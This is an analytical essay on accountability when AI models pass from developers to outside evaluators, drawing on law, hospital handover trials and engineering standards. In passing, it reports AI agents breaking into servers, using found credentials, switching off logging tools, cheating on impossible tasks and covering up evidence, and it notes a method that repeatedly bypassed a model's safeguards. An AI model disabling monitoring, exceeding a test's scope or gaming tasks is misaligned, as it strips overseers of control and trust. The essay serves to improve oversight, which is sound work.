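Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas with a computer simulation of a simple security system. Adding guards could make the system worse because of shared failures. Relaxation made the system inefficient and aggravated the effect of shared failures. Sagan's remaining idea was overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they feel better protected, and the simulation did not support it as a cause of backfiring by itself. A simulation can't establish how real guards behave, let alone AI evaluators,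 but this one suggests that a developer choosing a second reviewer should look first for one with different information, and only then for a diligent one.

### What the law requires

Laws can assign duties where philosophers find that nobody has them. For handovers, it matters whether these laws cover models that developers use only internally, false statements to evaluators, and evaluators' own negligence.

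#### European Union

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the European market. Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model, and to give that documentation to regulators on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. If a software firm had built the freight company's agent on Larch, the model's known tendency to turn off logs would be an obvious thing to tell that firm.

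Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, Article 25 requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It also specifies when a company that modifies a system takes over the original provider's duties, although the original provider must still cooperate. This is one of the few legal rules written specifically for a handover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems.

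The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the rules for general-purpose models, is more specific about outside evaluators. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The Code also sensibly addresses the problem of many hands by requiring signatories to define who oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate.

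European law is weakest on models that never leave the company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. After the Hugging Face break-in, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, noted that Europe's reporting rules may therefore not cover the research prototype that ran most of the agents. Those agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The exclusion might not have covered the whole incident, because a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, but it would be strange for a company's duty to report an attack to depend on that share.

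A provider that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has no equivalent penalty for misleading a private evaluator, and it does not regulate how carefully the evaluator works.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to Johnson's solution. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can be liable for a defective product even if they were not at fault. But only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes, so the freight company would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

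#### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further on internal use. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, whether or not the models are released. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. "Catastrophic" means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Larch's deletion of one company's records would fall far short of that.

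SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The prohibition is not expressly limited to public statements, so it could arguably cover an answer to an evaluator. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A court would have to decide whether asking two colleagues, as the employee did, was a reasonable search. Only the state's attorney general can bring such a case, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

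The law requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess risks, and to report how far third parties were involved before a release. It does not require an outside audit. A company that breaks a promise in its framework can face a penalty, which gives companies some reason to keep their promises but also a reason to promise less.

California's privacy agency has issued stricter rules for cybersecurity audits. They took effect in 2026, and the first reports are due in 2028. A company must make a good-faith effort to disclose all relevant facts to its auditor and must not misrepresent any. The auditor may not base findings primarily on management's assertions or attestations. These rules protect personal information and do not cover a model's dangerous abilities, but they directly address what went wrong at Larch's developer. Applied to AI evaluations,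 they would have required the developer to search seriously for the facts and prevented the evaluator from treating an unchecked answer as its main evidence.

#### Federal law and pending bills

At the federal level, the September 2026 accord between President Trump and AI executives is only "morally binding", so it gives nobody a legal claim. An older law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency, so lying to the government's own testers at CAISSI could lead to prosecution. Lying to METR would instead fall under contract law or fraud. Neither route would apply to an honest employee who had not searched hard enough.

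Two Senate bills introduced in September 2025 would add duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and supply information on request before they could deploy those systems. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue developers over defective AI products and would limit developers' ability to escape liability through their contracts. The AI LEAD Act would weaken the last of Nissenbaum's barriers and help the freight company more than another evaluation requirement would, though the company would still have to prove a defect or a failure to warn.

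| Rule | Models used only internally | False statements to evaluators | An evaluator's own negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Research prototypes probably fall outside | Penalties for misleading the Commission, but not private evaluators | No specific duty |
| SB 53 | Covered if the risk is catastrophic | Arguably covered, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | No specific duty |
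| California's cybersecurity audit rules | Not aimed at AI models | Covered, for audits protecting personal information | Standards for independence and evidence |
| September 2026 accord | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Mainly concerns deployment | Concerns information given to the government | No specific duty |
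| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Mainly concerns products | Concerns warnings to users | No specific duty |

#### Can anyone sue a careless evaluator?

The last column is mostly empty because these rules focus on developers. That is reasonable, since developers build the models and earn the money. But an evaluator's report can influence a launch, and an injured customer might want to sue an evaluator that did its work badly.

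The nearest precedent is financial auditing. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants were not liable for mere negligence to a lender who had relied on their audit. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many American courts have since allowed claims by a limited group whom the accountant intended to inform. A court that treated AI evaluators the same way would probably side with Larch's evaluator against the freight company, because the company was only one of many possible customers. The developer that commissioned the report would have a better claim, but it also supplied the wrong answer.

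Few organisations can evaluate these systems, and several are nonprofits. If evaluators were liable to everyone, a large claim could bankrupt one, and others might protect themselves by refusing to draw conclusions. But an evaluator with no duty to the public has only its reputation and conscience to keep it careful when a deadline is close. A narrower duty to state prominently which conclusions depend on unchecked answers would be a small burden. Larch's launch committee would then have seen the weakness in the report before approving the release.

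### What contracts assign and evaluators disclaim

Without legal duties, the contract between developer and evaluator largely determines who is answerable. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and rules of engagement as legal safeguards when discussing how developers can prevent leaks. A non-disclosure agreement makes the evaluator responsible for keeping secrets, but it does not normally make the developer responsible for giving complete answers, or either party responsible to the people who may be harmed. An engagement letter could include such duties, but only if the developer agreed.

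When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it was unusually clear about the terms it had worked under. It had a standard non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change any conclusions or the tone because of the review. It could also freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on public information.

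But the contract gave OpenAI more power than the informal understanding suggested. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on METR to provide. It still considered the work an excellent step forward and supported trying evaluations without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship. It also thought it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks of sensitive information.

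An informal understanding lasts only as long as the people who made it are willing to honour it, and a review would matter most when an evaluator had found something alarming. METR's account suggests that OpenAI behaved well in June, but it can't show what OpenAI would have done with a worse result. METR was right not to ask the public to assume that OpenAI would have behaved well in that case too.

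The disclaimer also affects who is answerable under Kiener's test. METR openly declined an obligation to protect the public, so a person harmed by the model would have a weaker moral claim on METR than on an auditor who had accepted that obligation. This is fair to METR, which never had an auditor's powers. But it leaves the developer with nearly all the responsibility, and a developer that cites an outside evaluation as evidence of safety should acknowledge that responsibility. METR explained OpenAI's legal rights in a footnote, which someone who learned of the result from a news story would be unlikely to see.

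## Do structured handovers and better documents reduce failures?

A better handover might have saved the freight company's lost records, if the engineer's observation about the logging tool had reached the evaluator before the launch. Hospitals have the best measurements of what better handovers achieve, because doctors hand over patients so often that researchers can count the errors. Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues note in *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2024) that an average patient goes through 15 handovers in a five-day stay.

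### The I-PASS study

I-PASS is a method doctors use to hand over patients at the end of a shift. The departing doctor states how ill the patient is (illness severity), summarises the case (patient summary), lists what still needs doing (action list), and explains what might go wrong and how to respond (situation awareness and contingency plans). The receiving doctor then repeats the main points back (synthesis by receiver), which should reveal any misunderstanding while the departing doctor is still there to correct it.

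The main test of I-PASS is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), by Amy Starmer and colleagues. They studied children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, they counted errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then counted errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first count. The method called for both a spoken and a written handover for every patient. Junior doctors attended a two-hour workshop, practised in role-plays for an hour and had a computer module to study. Senior doctors watched real handovers and gave feedback.

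Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by such errors, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, or about one fewer injury for every 70 admissions. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4, a difference that could easily be chance, and doctors spent no less time with patients. Most of the resources needed were training and senior doctors' time.

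#### What the design leaves uncertain

Starmer's team compared each hospital with its own past rather than with hospitals randomly assigned to go without the method, so other changes that made care safer in the meantime could have contributed to the improvement. The hospitals started in three waves, which makes a single outside event an unlikely explanation. The rate of unpreventable injuries also stayed about the same, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement.

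The measurements were less reliable. The nurses who searched the records for possible errors knew whether I-PASS had started. Two doctors who did not know this then judged each case, but they initially agreed only about 70% of the time.

The benefits were also uneven. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals but rose slightly at two. One hospital's rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction would have been about 17%. Medication errors, which made up almost half of the total at the start, hardly changed. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining the patient fell from 43 to zero. Better handovers alone seem unlikely to explain such a complete drop, which may partly reflect how reviewers classified the cases.

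The hospitals adopted the whole programme at once, so the study can't show whether the repeating back, the written form, the training or the feedback helped most. Using the form alone may not produce the same improvement.

### Weaker results in later studies

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's extension to 32 hospitals, including adult wards. The share of spoken handovers that usually or always covered all five parts rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones from 10% to 74%. Junior doctors reported 47% fewer cases in which a bad handover harmed a patient.

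That last figure is larger than the 2014 result but less reliable. It depends on the memories of doctors who had been exposed to a campaign promoting I-PASS, and only 59% of the surveys came back. The study had no control group, and the organisers had chosen the 32 hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for the strength of their teams. Several authors also own shares in a company that trains hospitals in handovers, but they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no role in the company analysed the data.

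Randomised trials have been less encouraging. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed handover methods in *Making Healthcare Safer IV* and found only two randomised trials of I-PASS, neither of which showed a significant effect on patients' health. In one, clinicians in intensive care units felt better prepared for their shifts, but PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* reports no link between I-PASS and shorter stays, less time on a ventilator or fewer reintubations. The agency's reviewers reasonably point out that many such outcomes are not very sensitive to handovers.

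That explanation works less well for the other trial, in six children's intensive care units in Argentina, because its main outcome was preventable adverse events. The rate was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both with and without I-PASS, even though handovers had clearly improved. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but the 30% reduction in the 2014 study falls just outside the interval. Some units had used the method for only four months, which may have been too short.

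#### Training one side, or supplying only a form

Other trials tested less than the full programme. *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) describes a Vancouver trial in which nine of 18 hospital teams were randomly chosen for a 45-minute session on which patients to hand over and how. The trained teams handed over about a third more patients. Reviewers found medical errors in the care of 12 of their handed-over patients (4.8%) and eight of the other teams' (4.1%), too few to show whether the training raised or lowered the error rate.

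In the session, the teams were told to meet the night doctor in person, but they did so for only 49% of handovers. The same night doctors received patients from both groups. The trial therefore tested better preparation by the teams more than a better exchange between the teams and the night doctors.

A German trial described in *Making Healthcare Safer IV* came closer to testing a form on its own. Doctors in seven intensive care wards received a handover checklist on a tablet, with brief instructions. During the comparison periods they used a different checklist covering matters such as vaccination and insurance. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions to intensive care did not differ significantly. More than a quarter of the 41 studies reviewed in *Daily handover in surgery* introduced only a document, and nearly all 41 were before-and-after comparisons.

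Staff often believe a new method works whether or not patients' results improve. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, 60% of staff surveyed thought I-PASS had reduced errors and near misses, but records for nearly 2,000 patients showed no significant change in readmissions, infections or several other complications. Those outcomes may have been too crude to show a benefit, but the survey can't establish that there was one.

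#### What the reviews conclude

Allen-Dicker and colleagues found 42 studies of attempts to improve handovers between hospital doctors, only six of them randomised. Adverse events fell significantly in three of the 16 studies that measured them, and medical errors fell significantly in three of the seven that measured those. Deaths did not fall significantly in any of the four studies that examined them. Studies that combined training with a change to the handover process reported significant benefits more often than studies that tried only one of the two.

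The American agency was more favourable to I-PASS. It judged with moderate certainty that the method reduces errors and adverse events, but acknowledged that the evidence for better patient outcomes came almost entirely from the method's developers. Its reviewers first rated the certainty as low because of the study designs, then raised it partly because the theory made sense and partly because similar practices had worked in fields such as air travel. This is defensible, but the rating for hospitals already depends partly on evidence from other industries, so an AI company that relies on it should not count that evidence again as separate support.

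I-PASS probably reduces errors when a hospital adopts the whole programme and keeps checking how staff use it. The size of the benefit is much less certain, and the 30% reduction in injuries seems to reflect a good implementation rather than a typical one.

### Shift handovers in oil, gas and chemicals

Oil platforms and refineries run around the clock, so crews regularly take over equipment in the middle of a job. The case for better handovers in these industries rests mainly on accidents. In 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Day workers had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance, and the night crew started the pump without knowing this. According to Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that a failure to pass on information at shift handover was one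 of many factors.

The US Chemical Safety Board found two critical miscommunications among operating staff on the day of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. In a passage quoted by Human Factors 101, the board wrote that "BP had no policy for effective shift communication". BP also did not enforce formal shift handovers or require written records to ensure that information reached the next crew.

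Regulators also count poor communication among the causes of the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England that December. Relevant British guidance had been available since 1989. The Energy Institute, a professional body, summarises HSE research at 16 offshore companies that helps explain why the guidance did not prevent such failures. Some had not defined who was responsible for what at a handover or what information the next shift needed. Some gave staff little training and hardly ever checked how handovers went, and some left handovers out of their safety cases.

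HSE divides a handover into three steps: the outgoing staff prepare, the two sides exchange information, and the incoming staff cross-check it as they take responsibility. HSE wants them to meet face to face, use both speech and writing, and share responsibility for the result. It also wants companies to work out what the incoming staff need to know, which may differ from what the outgoing staff would think to write down.

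*Human factors* (2025), from Western Australia's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, gives similar advice. It recommends a log that requires specific information over a general form with room for notes, and it recommends that the two shifts discuss the log. The receiver should repeat critical messages so that the sender can confirm or correct them, much as in I-PASS. Handovers need extra time during maintenance or abnormal conditions, because misunderstandings are more likely then.

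This guidance is sensible, but we can't tell from accidents how much following it reduces risk. *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) describes measurable improvements from a site-wide programme at BP's Grangemouth refinery. The programme aimed to improve how staff communicated at shift change, which is easier to measure than a reduction in rare disasters.

### Do model cards and system cards do the same work?

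AI developers already publish several kinds of standard document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a short description of a model's intended uses, its test results for different groups of people or conditions, and its limitations. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed an equivalent for training data, which records why and how the data was collected, what it contains, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Developers also publish system cards, which are usually much longer than model cards or datasheets.

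Model cards help people who would otherwise know nothing about a model, but many are incomplete. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, while the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among the most neglected. A team taking over a model would particularly need the limitations and evaluation results.

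Liang and colleagues also ran a small experiment, adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. This suggests that users value documentation, but it does not show that they made fewer mistakes.

Large companies have not become steadily more open either. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the fall does not reflect only a change in behaviour. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release.

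A high score would show only that a company has disclosed something, not that the disclosure is right. METR needed internal data to judge that Anthropic's August risk report understated the company's acceleration. In the hospital trial in Argentina, doctors covered far more of the required items after adopting I-PASS, but patients suffered just as many preventable injuries. Completeness is worth having, but researchers can't assume that it prevents harm.

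#### What a published system card leaves unanswered

A receiving team needs to know which problems are still open and who is dealing with them. System cards sometimes disclose open problems, but disclosing a problem doesn't assign anyone to deal with it. A card can also record that a company considers a problem closed without showing whether whoever raised it agrees, as with Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4.

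Changes since testing are even harder to cover, because a card describes a model at about the time of its release. A card published at launch cannot include a fault that the developer discovers months later, such as OpenAI's accidental grading of the chain of thought. The company can update the card, but an evaluator or business customer who relied on the old version has to notice the change.

Some handovers have no system card. Cards accompany launches, and OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

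A longer card would solve only part of this. Competitors and attackers can read system cards too, so companies have good reasons to leave out unfixed weaknesses and the names of staff. Companies also don't learn whether a particular reader has understood the card. HSE's cross-check and the last step of I-PASS both depend on a known receiver who can ask a question and get an answer. A system card is useful for that receiver to read beforehand.

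### What carries over to AI

None of the trials described here involved an AI developer or evaluator, and the hospital results apply to some AI handovers better than others. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* covered only handovers within a hospital unit, where one doctor replaces another at a change of shift. It treats transfers between units as a different problem, because the patient's needs have changed and an entirely new team takes over to provide a different kind of care.

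Staff who take turns responding to an incident at an AI company are much like doctors changing shifts. A conversation about what was still unexplained, with time for questions, could plausibly have alerted the leaders of OpenAI's July response to the agents' message board. A developer handing a model to an evaluator is more like a hospital transferring a patient to another unit. The two teams may use different methods and mean different things by a word such as "safe", so a short summary is less likely to be enough.

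Doctors on the same ward also have little to gain from misleading each other, whereas a developer may have a launch date or a trade secret to protect. Repeating a message back can show that the evaluator has misunderstood it, but not that the developer has left something out. At the Nimrod handover meetings, a receiver who accurately repeated what BAE Systems said would have repeated a false impression. So evaluators still need to test what they can for themselves.

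AI companies would also find it much harder to measure the benefit. Starmer's team needed thousands of admissions to detect a fall in errors. A frontier developer hands only a few models a year to outside evaluators, so it would learn almost nothing from counting serious accidents before and after introducing a new procedure.

Trying an active exchange now would still be reasonable. A call in which the evaluator restates which version it has, what the developer has told it and what remains unresolved might take an hour out of an evaluation lasting weeks, so even a benefit much smaller than the one in the 2014 study would probably justify the time. In Larch's case, the evaluator could have used such a call to ask how the developer knew that no model had interfered with the monitoring. The employee would then have had to admit to asking only two colleagues.

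## What should a handover from developer to evaluator contain?

A call about Larch would work better if both sides had the same written record. AI developers and evaluators have no agreed format for such a record. The car industry has had to solve a similar problem, because carmakers buy many safety-critical parts from suppliers who may know little about the finished vehicle.

### Tools from other kinds of engineering

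ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It requires a customer and supplier who share development work to write a development interface agreement. According to a summary by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, each side names a safety manager. The two sides set safety targets and agree which activities each will carry out, what they will exchange and which departments or people are responsible. Companies often put this in a table, with a row for each task and a letter under each party's name to show whether that party does, supports or approves the work. The standard also has a separate part on production, operation, service and decommissioning (ISO, 2018), so the two sides have to plan for the years after delivery.

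A table like this makes unassigned tasks easy to spot. At Larch's developer, one such task was searching the company's records before anyone answered the questionnaire.

The standard also covers parts that engineers design before they know exactly where the parts will go, such as the ready-made circuit designs that Semiconductor Engineering describes inside chips for driver-assistance systems. The maker of such a part, called a "safety element out of context", has to design it around assumptions about how customers will use it. The chipmaker Renesas explains that the part can go into a product if those assumptions can be shown to be valid during integration. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a page from a chip safety manual, requires the company that builds the chip into a larger system to verify and fulfil every assumption.

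A general-purpose AI model is nearly always out of context in this sense, but unlike the carmaker, an evaluator may be unable to confirm the assumptions itself. It can test Larch on the assumption that a person approves every deletion, but only the freight company can ensure that this happens. An AI handover record therefore has to name who can confirm each assumption, and this may be someone outside both the developer and the evaluator.

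Safety cases also depend on assumptions, which an assumption register lists in one place. For each assumption, the register gives the part of the argument that depends on it, the evidence for it, the person who monitors it and the events that would make it false. Without a register, reviewers have to find the assumptions themselves. The Frontier Model Forum describes reviewers tracing an argument from evidence to conclusion to look for unstated assumptions and circular reasoning. The table of OpenAI's assurances that METR published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a short register of this kind, but it did not name anyone at OpenAI who vouched for an answer or list any event that would require an answer to be reconsidered.

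### What the current AI proposals require

OpenAI's playbook from May 2026 is the most specific about the test itself. OpenAI wants evaluators to state whether they are estimating the most a model can do, testing its safeguards or comparing it with other models. It also wants them to describe the tasks, the exact system they tested, the budget, the elicitation and their checks for misleading results. These checks can change a result a great deal. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from cheating.

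The playbook also explains why an evaluator should describe its agent software. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build software that repeated one method of bypassing the safeguards throughout a conversation. The software obtained forbidden cyberattack content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Somebody typing the same requests into a chat window might have concluded that the safeguards were strong. OpenAI asks evaluators who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. This is a reasonable minimum, but METR's poor results with Codex in 2025 show why evaluators also need time to try alternatives.

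Most of these requirements fall on the evaluator. OpenAI commits to sharing advice on elicitation, and reasoning traces where evaluators need them, but the playbook does not require anyone at the company to respond to the evaluator's findings. In a footnote, OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment. Larch's behaviour with the logging tool would call for that kind of test.

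The Frontier Model Forum's report is more useful for deciding what a developer should hand over, because it matches the assessor's access to the kind of assessment. An assessor who repeats the developer's tests needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. An assessor who attacks the safeguards needs a model with realistic safeguards and a list of known weaknesses, so as not to spend time rediscovering them. The report describes what member companies do or are considering, and does not set a standard. It also advises giving assessors only the information they need, which leaves the developer to judge what an outsider might find important.

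Of the groups making these proposals, METR wants the closest look at a developer's internal operations. It wants to analyse the developer's internal incidents and whether its training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. It also wants to study whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. METR's approach is the most likely of these to have led an evaluator to the engineer who repaired Larch's logging tool.

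Evaluators have also begun to set conditions together. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and a standard for their work, AEF-1. A handover record could specify how much access is sufficient for a particular test. Canadian government advice is closer to OpenAI's playbook. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators specify the configuration they tested and report their uncertainty, but withhold details that could help someone misuse the system.

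The proposals mostly cover what evaluators should see and report. They contain much less about who must resolve an open item, who must respond to a finding and when a result stops being valid, so those parts of a handover record have to come from the car industry's agreements.

### A completed record for Larch

Suppose the developer had prepared such a record before the evaluator's two weeks of testing. The staff who filled it in had to write down where they had looked, so they searched the company's bug tracker and found the engineer's repair. The record might look like this:

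| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Checkpoint L-41, delivered on 12 January in two copies: one with the safeguards planned for release, one with no filters or refusal training |
| Differences from the planned release | The release will have another round of training, on customer-service conversations, and a shorter system prompt |
| Intended use | Agents that update orders and shipping records in a customer's systems, for up to eight hours between human checks |
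| Claim to test | During this work, Larch does not interfere with monitoring or delete data without permission |
| Assumptions | A1: Larch cannot change the customer's logging system. The customer confirms this before connecting Larch<br>A2: The customer keeps backups that Larch cannot reach. The customer confirms this too |
| Known incidents | 9 November, checkpoint L-33: Larch switched off a logging tool in 14 of about 2,000 runs. An engineer repaired the tool, but nobody changed the model |
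| Open items | O1: Why did this happen, and does L-41 still do it? Owner: Hanna Brandt, head of training. Due 23 January<br>O2: Twelve of the developer's own test tasks may be impossible. Owner: Peter Oduya, head of monitoring. Due 16 January |
| Limits on access | The evaluator can read the chain of thought, but cannot fine-tune the model or look inside it |
| Limits on the test | Agents may download public software. They may not open accounts, use credentials they find or publish anything online. If one does, the evaluator stops all runs and phones the developer within four hours |
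| Events that require retesting | Further training, a change to the safeguards or tools, a new kind of use, or another case of interference with monitoring |
| Response to findings | Ruth Calder, who approves launches, answers each finding in writing within five working days and before release |
| Expiry | 12 July, or the first event that requires retesting |

The planned customer-service training would require a retest, so both sides know from the first day to leave time to test the final version. The expiry date matters even if nobody changes the model, because people find new ways to use it and new tools to connect to it. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered only the following six months, and only if OpenAI's progress stayed on trend.

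The handover should mention the impossible tasks, even if they seem minor. METR found that in the Hugging Face incident, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI's playbook had warned in May that broken tasks were common enough that evaluators should check for them routinely.

Larch's developer also makes statements that the evaluator cannot fully check. Each has a signatory and an account of the evidence:

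| Attestation | Signatory | Evidence | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward or penalise anything in the chain of thought | Hanna Brandt | A search of the scoring code for every run since L-20. Nobody searched earlier runs | A sample of the search results, but not the code |
| The company knows of no interference with monitoring apart from the November incident | Peter Oduya | Searches of the bug tracker and incident log, and written replies from 11 of 13 team leaders | The replies, and interviews with two engineers of its choice |
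| The two copies of L-41 differ only in their filters and refusal training | Hanna Brandt | The automatic record of how staff built each copy | Whether the copies perform alike on harmless tasks |

A signature gives Oduya a reason to chase the two team leaders who have not replied, though it does not make a statement true. The evaluator can also use the evidence column to judge how far to trust each statement.

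The evaluator's first priority should be the incident with the logging tool. METR argued in an October 2026 post listed in its *Updates* that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because models are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Larch may only have been trying to work faster, but missing logs would also hide anything else it did.

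#### The evaluator's acceptance

The evaluator then replies in its own words. A useful reply might read:

> We have received both copies of L-41. We understand that an earlier checkpoint switched off a logging tool and that you don't yet know why, so we will test for this first. We have not checked your statement about training and will say so on the first page of our report. We are responsible for the design of our tests, the accuracy of our results and telling Ruth Calder promptly what we find. We are not responsible for later versions, for customers' logs and backups, or for the decision to release Larch. We can't yet accept the entry on differences from the release, because we haven't seen the new system prompt.

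The refusal in the last paragraph is a good sign, since an evaluator that accepts every entry at once may not have read them closely. The developer now has to supply the prompt or admit that the evaluation will not cover it, and correct any misunderstanding before testing starts. The launch committee should receive the list of what the evaluator does not take responsibility for. Otherwise, it might believe that somebody outside the company has checked customers' backups.

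### When a successor team takes over

If Larch's monitoring passes to a new team a year later, the record needs to name who has the authority to stop Larch, in which products, and whether they need anyone's permission. The new team should prove it can do this by stopping a test copy, because being named in the record doesn't show that a person's login works. If a product manager keeps control of shutdowns, that manager also has to accept the record and agree how quickly to act when the team asks for one.

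The old team should list every temporary setting and the date it should end, including any filter that somebody loosened for a week. It should also pass on unanswered questions from outside evaluators and anything it has promised them. Both teams then sign an agreement stating the day and hour the handover takes effect. The old team keeps the duty to watch Larch and the power to stop it until that time, when both pass to the new team. One of the old team's engineers should stay available for the first month or so, since nobody can write down everything they know.

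### Would the record have prevented past failures?

Ariane 5 is the accident that a record like this would have been most likely to prevent. The record would have listed the engineers' reason for leaving the variable unprotected as an assumption, and someone on the Ariane 5 project would have had to confirm it. That would at least have given them a reason to ask for the missing trajectory.

A handover record would have helped the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators only partly. Engineers could have listed the cancelled daily flip as a change, and the discrepancies in the thruster data as an open item with an owner and a deadline. But a longer record could not have replaced the experienced people who never moved to the new team.

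Giving MCAS more power on the 737 MAX would clearly have counted as an event requiring reassessment, but Boeing would still have had to report it. AI evaluators have the advantage that they can rerun part of their test on the public model on launch day. A very different result would be a reason to ask what had changed. They can't do this with a model that never leaves the company.

With the Nimrod, the list of open items would have forced BAE Systems either to disclose the hazards it had left open or to sign a false statement. It might still have signed, and no form can prevent that. QinetiQ could also have copied the list into its acceptance without reading the reports. The list would probably have helped if each organisation had honestly believed that another had done the work. If one had deliberately concealed something, the list would mainly have made it easier to establish afterwards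 who had lied. To catch a lie in time, evaluators need information that the developer has not prepared for them, such as results from their own tests or conversations with the developer's staff.

#### Two cyber tests in July 2026

The best AI cases for trying out the record come from OpenAI (2026), a post about tests that spread beyond their intended limits. On 25 July the UK institute began an evaluation in which agents had to break into three connected simulated environments. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had turned off the filters that block cyberattacks. The instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet.

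The institute later identified 19 events outside the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The model used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet, though the setup did not work. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

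Larch's record has an entry for limits on the test. A similar entry would probably have exposed the missing rule, because someone would have had to write down what agents could do online. The agents might still have ignored the rule, since many of those that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. A four-hour deadline for notifying the developer would have been more dependable, and OpenAI would not have waited six days to hear about its model.

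The other case involved Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test environment, so they could reach the internet. A target's invented name happened to match a real web address, so a model broke into the real website, where it also found and used login credentials.

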